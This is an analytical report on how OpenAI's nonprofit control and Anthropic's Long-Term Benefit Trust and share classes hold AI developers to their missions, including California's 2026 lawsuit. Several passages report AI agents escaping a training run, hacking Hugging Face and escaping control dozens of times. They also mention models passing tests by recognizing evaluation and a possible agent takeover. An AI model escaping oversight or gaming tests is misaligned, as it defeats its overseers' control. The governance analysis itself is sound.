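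OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. It fulfilled one of the two commitments that were not yet due when Christiano became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other commitment was to report publicly each year on the company's progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published a report when the reviewers wrote, and it does not seem to have done so by early December 2026. The memorandum requires reports at least once a year but gives no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time.

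### The missing word in the mission

Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, because its tax filing for 2024, made public in November 2025, dropped the word "safely". The filing also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) places the change in a longer history of revisions. OpenAI has replied that the wording evolved but the goal stayed the same, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*.

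The change has less legal effect than the headlines suggest. Directors owe their duties to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the summary of it in a tax form. California's memorandum kept the certificate's mission unchanged and required the company to adopt the same one. To change its version, the company now needs the Foundation's written approval and must give the attorney general 21 days' notice.

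However, the certificate's mission doesn't contain the word "safely" either. Jennings's office described it as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, which suggests that Delaware would read safety into it, and a judge might too. But a director who wanted to cite the mission against a risky release would have a stronger case if the word were there.

### Musk's lawsuit and California's

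Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued to enforce its original purpose, opposing the plan to end nonprofit control. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join the lawsuit, saying it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The case went to trial in 2026, and the jury rejected Musk's claims.

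The jury's verdict against Musk binds the parties but sets no precedent about who may sue over a charity's mission. It also did not decide whether OpenAI has kept its promises to California and Delaware, which OpenAI made after Musk sued. Donors generally have only a limited right to sue over how a charity uses their money, while attorneys general have a much clearer right. Musk's defeat gives other founders and donors little reason to expect to win a similar suit.

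A good reason to limit private lawsuits is that a competitor could use one to slow down a developer while claiming to protect the mission. But private plaintiffs can uncover facts that officials don't publish. Kolter's account of the SSC's delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both came from testimony in Musk's case.

Bonta, the California Attorney General, brought his own lawsuit on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company and the Foundation of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. It also repeats a warning, attributed to current and former OpenAI employees, about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano had used the same words when he joined the Foundation's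 board.

The two legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and Bonta could have brought both against a developer with no nonprofit parent. This route may be easier, since the state can show a public nuisance without proving what directors were thinking or defining a "safety and security issue". Still, the first major enforcement action over loss of control at OpenAI does not depend on the company's special structure.

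The lawsuit also raises doubts about how much the attorney general learned from the regular meetings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The larger figure covers losses of control, not successful attacks.

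OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's and Meta's incidents support the first claim, but they do not show that the problem was unavoidable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

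An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more. Bonta alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped from a training run and gained access to an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge could order OpenAI to make such runs stop automatically, whether or not the SSC has the authority to demand it.

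## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission after a stock market listing?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust) supervises Anthropic's mission, and its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. No attorney general supervises the mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's, because no charity controls Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under a charter that gives outside investors very little power over the trustees. The co-founders have more power, because they can overrule the trust if enough employees join them. The trust therefore protects the mission well against outside investors, but less well against the people who run the company.

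### The design of 2023

Anthropic first wrote the trust into its investment documents in 2021, under the name Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company worked with lawyers and governance scholars to find weaknesses in the design. In 2023 it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. The shares had little investment value but carried the right to elect directors.

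The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Investors who joined in 2023 or later got one board seat.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do, according to the company's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. They have to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, but they make the choice themselves. Outsiders therefore can't buy or vote their way into the trust, but they also can't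 correct trustees who choose badly or grow too close to management.

Courts are also unlikely to correct the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Delaware lets the trust agreement name someone else to enforce the trust. Anthropic's agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If the trustees kept a reckless director in office, everyone the agreement names to challenge them would have a financial interest in Anthropic.

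The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. With enough warning, the trust's directors could try to stop a sale of Anthropic's best model. Neither example covers training a model or testing it inside the company, which is how the incidents of summer 2026 began.

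### How the trustees have used their power

The trustees have used their votes to appoint experienced executives. Jay Kreps, a technology entrepreneur, served on the board for two years until May 2026. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, praised Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's "societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft.

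Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis followed on April 14, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority, 17 months ahead of the deadline.

The trust's majority on the board lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on May 22. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged the trustees to fill it. So for at least four months, while Anthropic prepared its listing, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. An empty seat weakens the trust more than anyone else because filling seats is nearly its only power.

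The trustees are not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed a decision by management. This could be because executives already take the trustees' likely reaction into account, so there is nothing to oppose, or because the trustees approve of whatever the executives want.

The mix of backgrounds among the trustees has changed a good deal. Two of the first five had worked on AI risk: Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND. Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson, interim head of the US branch of Effective Ventures.

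Christiano and Matheny left. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). By July the trustees were Shah, Cuéllar, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). On October 21 they added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

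Cuéllar has probably left the trust since then. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, listed only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as trustees before Stubbs joined, and the final prospectus showed one of the five positions as vacant. With four trustees, a majority requires three votes, and a two-two tie is possible.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). It sold about 956 million of them, existing shareholders sold another 24 million, and the banks could buy up to 147 million more. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

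The new charter has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
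| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The trust (a single share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most things that stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

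Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest business partners out of that vote. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and regain their votes. Many of these partners also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Their contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

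The founders keep their majority however many shares Anthropic sells, because their Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the votes instead of a fixed number. If 1 billion Class A shares are entitled to vote, the Class F share counts for about 1.004 billion votes. If Anthropic issues enough stock to double the number of voting Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too.

The founders needed supervoting shares because they own so little of the company. Amodei's stake of about 2% is one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders also hold ordinary Class A shares, totaling roughly 13% of the company by Financial Express's figures. Amazon and Google's combined 28% doesn't vote, so the founders' 13% is about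 18% of the stock that does. If they all voted the same way, they would control about 59% of the general vote, with 50.1% from Class F and another 9% from their Class A shares.

No single founder controls the Class F share. Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can usually decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

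If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes are in favor. The Class F votes then split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. So ordinary stockholders have real influence only when the founders are deadlocked. Some decisions require more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus.

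Founders can lose their place in the LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause by the other founders. The arrangement begins to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. So at least five of the seven founders would have to drop out, and the founders' extra votes would last about 18 months after that.

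After that, Class A stockholders would elect directors to the three seats outside the trust's control, and the trust would keep its seats. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

The trustees can only advise the company and elect or remove directors, so the board would decide a dispute with the founders by majority vote, which takes four of its seven directors.

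Reports have differed on whether the trustees can freely fill all four of their board seats. According to Zinner, the final prospectus gives the trust four seats, but the trustees can fill only three on their own and need additional approval for the fourth. By some accounts, that approval must come from the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

She can sit on this committee because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board. When one holder has that power, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors choose nominees. The trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. If the committee can also refuse the trust's fourth director, a founder has a say in whether the trust gets a majority of the board.

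| Situation on the board | Trust's directors | Directors elected by stockholders | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats full, both sides united | 4 | 3 | The trust |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | Nobody, unless the chief executive can break the tie |
| One of the trust's directors sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The founders, until the trustees replace that director |

The founders are almost certain to get the three votes in the third column, since their share decides who wins those seats. Investors no longer have their guaranteed seat from 2023. If the listing charter keeps the old rule on ties, Amodei has the advantage in the second row on everything except matters that concern the chief executive personally.

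The trust is in the best position if it already has four reliable directors when a dispute begins. Replacing a director during the dispute requires the agreement of at least three of the four current trustees, a willing candidate and, for the fourth seat, the extra approval. The board could release a model before the replacement took office.

It also matters which directors hear about a danger. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, and both hold seats that belong to the trust, although Anthropic never said who appointed Liddell and loops worked it out by elimination. The Standard's report on the filing doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. If executives ignored them, the two members would need two more votes on the full board. The committee also has no majority when its two members disagree.

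This arithmetic bears on an old argument about whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's. In late 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that it could not, according to Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic about the trust's design, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel was right at the time, because the trust elected only one of five directors. With four of seven, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei in a single meeting, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, though the founders' options after such a dismissal have since changed.

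### How the founders and employees can overrule the trust

The 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders overrule the trustees, but Anthropic didn't publish the threshold. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the trust might therefore have no power, because Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few big investors could reach the threshold, the trustees could act only when those investors didn't object.

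loops read the company charter in force in October 2026 and found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the trust consented and several classes of stockholders agreed by large majorities. loops concluded that the means of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. A separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way, was also secret.

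The listing gave insiders most of the power to overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus on the Substack newsletter thezvi, found that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders hold the Class F share, and the employees hold Class E, which exists for a short list of special matters. The founders could not end the trust if the employees objected.

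How often that would happen depends on how much of the Class E vote the founders need and who holds it. Employees hold these votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Early employees tend to have the most stock, so they probably dominate the class, although Anthropic had about 5,300 staff by September 2026.

The link to charity may select for people who care about Anthropic's mission. But their favorite causes receive more money if the share price rises, so they, like the founders, have some reason to resist a costly halt.

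In 2023, much the same coalition defeated OpenAI's board without any votes, by threatening to leave. A similar coalition at Anthropic could lawfully take away the trust's powers without anyone having to resign. Trustees who know this will think hard before supporting the removal of a popular chief executive.

The procedure can also protect the trust. Suppose the founders wanted to abolish it because its directors had blocked the release of a dangerous model. They would have to persuade employees who may have seen the test results. Some of these employees would probably know more about the model than any trustee. A vote would also take time to organize, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime if management obeyed the board.

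Two of the five conditions for averting a dangerous decision now depend on Anthropic's employees, who decide whether to obey the board and help decide whether the trust's authority stands. The trust is likely to meet both conditions if it has convinced the staff, and may well fail both if it hasn't. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent, as in the earlier worked example, would make Anthropic's structure look weaker than it is.

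Outside investors have lost most of the leverage that worried Stein-Perlman. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, but Amazon and Google now hold stock without votes. Even if every other outside investor united against the founders, they would have less than half of the general vote, too little for a supermajority. Anthropic has yet to meet Stein-Perlman's demand for proof, which now means showing that the trust can do something the founders and employees, rather than the investors, dislike.

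The secrecy was itself a problem, because for three years Anthropic pointed to the trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety ahead of profit, while outsiders couldn't check the terms. Even basic facts were hard to establish. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had appointed a majority of the board, Kingston suspected that the company was counting Daniela Amodei toward that majority. The secrecy also meant that others could learn little from the trust, which Anthropic had called an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to them. Private companies do usually keep such agreements to themselves, but the rules for selling shares to the public eventually forced Anthropic to disclose details that it had not volunteered.

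### Are these the right trustees?

Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The record supports this, because none of the four people who are probably trustees now has made a career of studying how AI systems escape control. Christiano, who has made a career of it, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The company's explanations for its recent choices also focus on AI's effects on society. Shah said the trust needed Cuéllar because AI was reshaping security and the balance of power between nations, according to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. These subjects are serious and fall within the trust's purpose, but expertise in them is little help in judging whether a model passed its tests because it recognized that it was being tested.

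One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't inspect models. A trustee must judge whether a candidate will ask hard questions and stand up to a chief executive, and a former central banker may be good at that. Bernanke also has experience of institutions that hid their risks until they failed. Trustees can take the danger seriously without being specialists. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

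This reply would be more convincing if the trustees had used their seats to put a specialist in AI risk on the board. The directors they have chosen come from software, entertainment, government and the drug industry. Anthropic's founders know a great deal about AI risk, but the trust is supposed to check them. If the founders insist that a model is safe, those four directors will find it hard to explain why it isn't. The vacancy among the trustees is a chance to change this.

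### Insiders in place of investors

In 2026, Anthropic gave its founders extra votes for the first time. The aim was to insulate them from pressure by outside stockholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In its prospectus, the company calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that the mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to stockholders (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

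Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept such costs. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. According to The Straits Times, it also chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so it could use the computing power for research and safety. A stock market investor might have objected to either decision.

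But the founders made these choices before they had any extra votes, at a private company whose investors had invested knowing its mission. The choices are evidence of the founders' past intentions. A governance structure has to work even if those intentions change or the founders misjudge a model in good faith.

The founders' share is also less necessary for insulating the company from investors than it looks. Without it, investors could have elected three directors, and the trust would still have elected four. The share mainly adds protection on questions that go to all stockholders, such as mergers, changes to the charter and any general vote to end the trust. Those questions matter a great deal for the mission, but a narrower share with votes only on them could have provided the same protection and left investors to elect the other three directors.

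That might not have been safer, because investors could have used the three seats to press for speed. But investors sometimes press for safety instead. According to the Straits Times, activist stockholders at Meta spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes could defeat anything they proposed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Anthropic's public investors could be outvoted in the same way if they asked for stronger safeguards than the founders wanted.

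Anthropic's founders are more constrained than Zuckerberg. Four of them have to agree, they can't elect a majority of the board, and they need the employees' help against the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) still describes a concentration of authority in a small group whose judgment on safety may shape Anthropic's models for years. The group is also unusually close. Its members left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and all seven have stayed for more than five years, so they may be slow to notice a mistake they all share.

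The checks on the founders are due to get stronger, but probably late. In 2023 Anthropic argued that a company needs more checks as it becomes more powerful. The Class E stock ends when the Class F share does, so the employees' and founders' joint power over the trust would end too, and the trust would become the dominant force at the company. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. Until then, trustees who want to stop something the founders are determined to do will have to win over the staff.

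## Do these structures survive pressure from investors, rivals and governments?

Anthropic's trustees can do little without the staff's support. Some legal scholars see this as an example of a general rule that whoever supplies a company's money and talent ends up controlling it, whatever the charter says. Events up to December 2026 partly support this view. Investors and suppliers have weakened the special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic without destroying them. Competition has done more damage, since Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in 2026, arguing that keeping it would help nobody if rivals did not do the same. No charter can prevent a government from overruling a developer.

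### Why control might follow money and talent

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Their example is a "clean" company whose stockholders would mostly like it to stay clean. A bidder who plans to raise profits by making the company "dirty" offers a high price for their shares. Each stockholder owns too little to affect the outcome and so feels little responsibility for it, and many sell. Directors who see a bid coming make the company dirty themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize profit, which has the same effect even without a bidder.

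The usual remedies take power away from stockholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or setting up a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. An AI start-up needs skilled researchers and computing power, which are scarce and therefore expensive. It has too little cash to pay for them, so it pays in shares. The researchers and cloud companies, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", then want a higher share price as much as any investor does. Unlike ordinary investors, they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

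Being paid in shares also changes how much risk employees will accept. Those on a fixed salary have a reason to prefer caution, because they could lose their jobs if the company collapsed but would gain little if it became much more valuable. Employees with shares would receive a large part of the gains. When OpenAI's staff revolted in November 2023, outside investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's stock at zero. After Altman returned, a sale went through in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

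Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita reached a similar view within weeks of the revolt, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). In Matteo Gatti's summary for Jotwell, Tallarita argues that Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI but could have acquired most of what made the company valuable by hiring Altman and the key researchers, without paying the stockholders anything. He thinks a stricter contract would not have solved the problem, because investors would have backed a competitor with vaguer commitments. If so, the developers that grow large enough to matter will tend to be those whose commitments leave room for profit.

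Tallarita also doubts that control rights would work on the technology itself. Corporate law deals with unforeseen events by giving someone the right to decide what happens to an asset, but that right is worth little if the asset is an AI that nobody can switch off. This objection is weaker than the others, because the main use of these structures is to stop a dangerous model before anyone loses control of it. Tallarita concludes that corporate governance can help during a transition but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

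OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence against the drift theory. Investors wanted a more conventional company and got the profit cap removed, but two attorneys general helped to keep the nonprofit in control. Tallarita was writing about private arrangements, whereas this one held because public officials could go to court over it. No public official can do the same for Anthropic's structure.

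In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite of drift, that self-appointed guardians will sacrifice too much of the investors' money. They think this risk explains why Anthropic originally gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" over its trust. Their explanation also gives Tallarita some support, since it suggests that investors wanted a way out before they would fund a company with guardians.

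### Computing bills, conditional funding and staff shares

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's count. Its cloud agreements, most of which it can't cancel, account for about $450 billion over seven to ten years. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, when its annualized revenue was about $67 billion.

A short pause costs much less than these figures suggest. Six weeks of cloud payments comes to between $5 billion and $7 billion, and Anthropic can still use the computers to serve customers or run safety tests during the pause. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and raised over $100 billion more in November. Together, these would cover the cloud payments for about four years if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. So the listing made Anthropic better able to afford caution, as Amodei claimed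 at the time. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, because the contracts only make sense for a company that keeps growing.

Some funding depends directly on commercial success. Amazon announced in April 2026 that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if the company reached certain commercial milestones. Under terms like these, a company that delays a product can lose its next investment as well as the product's sales. Amazon can withhold money even though its shares carry no ordinary vote at Anthropic.

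The evidence on staff is mixed. A company with over $200 billion can afford to pay researchers in cash, which removes the original reason for paying them in shares, but those who already hold shares still have a stake in the price. But they don't all push for speed. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. A current employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. Amodei called for slower development soon afterwards. Nobody outside the company knows whether the staff's alarm prompted his call, but the superstakeholder theory doesn't predict such pressure from people who own stock.

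OpenAI put off its own listing the same month. Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public and said that safety and alignment work had to come first. He also said it was unacceptable to take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, reported the decision on September 12, the day Altman backed Amodei's call.

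The safety reasons for postponing OpenAI's public listing came after reports that it might be delayed. In June, during a volatile spell in the market, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, though it might list earlier if business picked up. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and had no urgent need for more. Altman may have been sincere, but the postponement is poor evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

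It is also uncertain whether staying private is safer. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that public investors could push for safety, since they own a company whose AI agents do much of its work and are hard to supervise. They would want to avoid an incident that led to lawsuits or lost customers. But stockholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so this pressure is weaker against the catastrophes that the structures exist to prevent than against moderate accidents.

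### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Founders who sell their company before settling its legal structure have to ask the buyer for safeguards. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. They believed that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and they considered a structure used by nonprofit groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research instead.

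DeepMind had little to bargain with. It had lost money for years, it depended on Google for funding and computing power, and Google already owned it. Its researchers could have left together, but they would have needed another backer about as rich as Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this by taking money from large technology companies without selling them control. But a supplier can have almost as much power over a company as an owner if the company depends on it alone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Anthropic is less exposed because it has several suppliers, not because of the trust. Google and Amazon each account for about a quarter of its $450 billion in cloud agreements, so losing either would hurt badly but probably wouldn't shut the company down.

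### How competition changed Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and Anthropic promised not to go ahead without them. The promise was in company policy, not the charter, so the board could change it without stockholder approval.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy once. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level before fully defining the fourth, although the 2023 policy required that definition first. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the requirement in an October 2024 revision.

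Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, went much further. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while competitors carried on, and denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure.

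The trust had only a small formal role in this. Under the previous version, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. The trust's directors were still a minority of the board, and the trustees are not known to have objected. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* reports that, under the new version, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, give final approval to reports on a model's risks, which then go to the board and the trust. The trustees are therefore more likely to know about a danger, but they still have to act through the directors.

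Kaplan's explanation, that a halt achieves nothing if rivals take the same risk, illustrates the fifth condition. It may be right, but it would also be convenient for a fast-growing company to believe. Either way, Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it as it was about to become hard to keep, the pattern supporters of binding legal forms warn about. Putting the promise in the charter would have made it harder to drop, though the founders and the board together could probably still have dropped it.

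Amodei doesn't think a company's good intentions are enough either. In a January 2026 essay, which Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei predicted that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting autonomously, and wrote that "the only solution is legislation".

By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The essay proposed three steps:

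1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators regardless of what others did, but it made no such commitment to slow down, which was part of the second step. That step needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. The help did not come quickly. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

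Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, followed the same division. According to thezvi, the company would host evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but would pace its development only together with the rest of the industry. It also expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. Yet according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft.

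On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said without conditions that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. His public statement gave the trustees no new power to enforce this commitment.

Investors already knew from the prospectus about the six-week delay that Amodei announced on November 30, according to Tech Trenches. The new measures were a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic could detect misuse better, and a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. By then Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*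 (2026) reports.

The most natural way to reconcile all this is that Anthropic will accept a short delay that its rivals don't share, but not a long one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would carry on. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic's leaders would make that judgment themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting an industry that polices itself set the pace, and in particular to letting the head of the company that is winning the race do so.

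### When the government overrules the company

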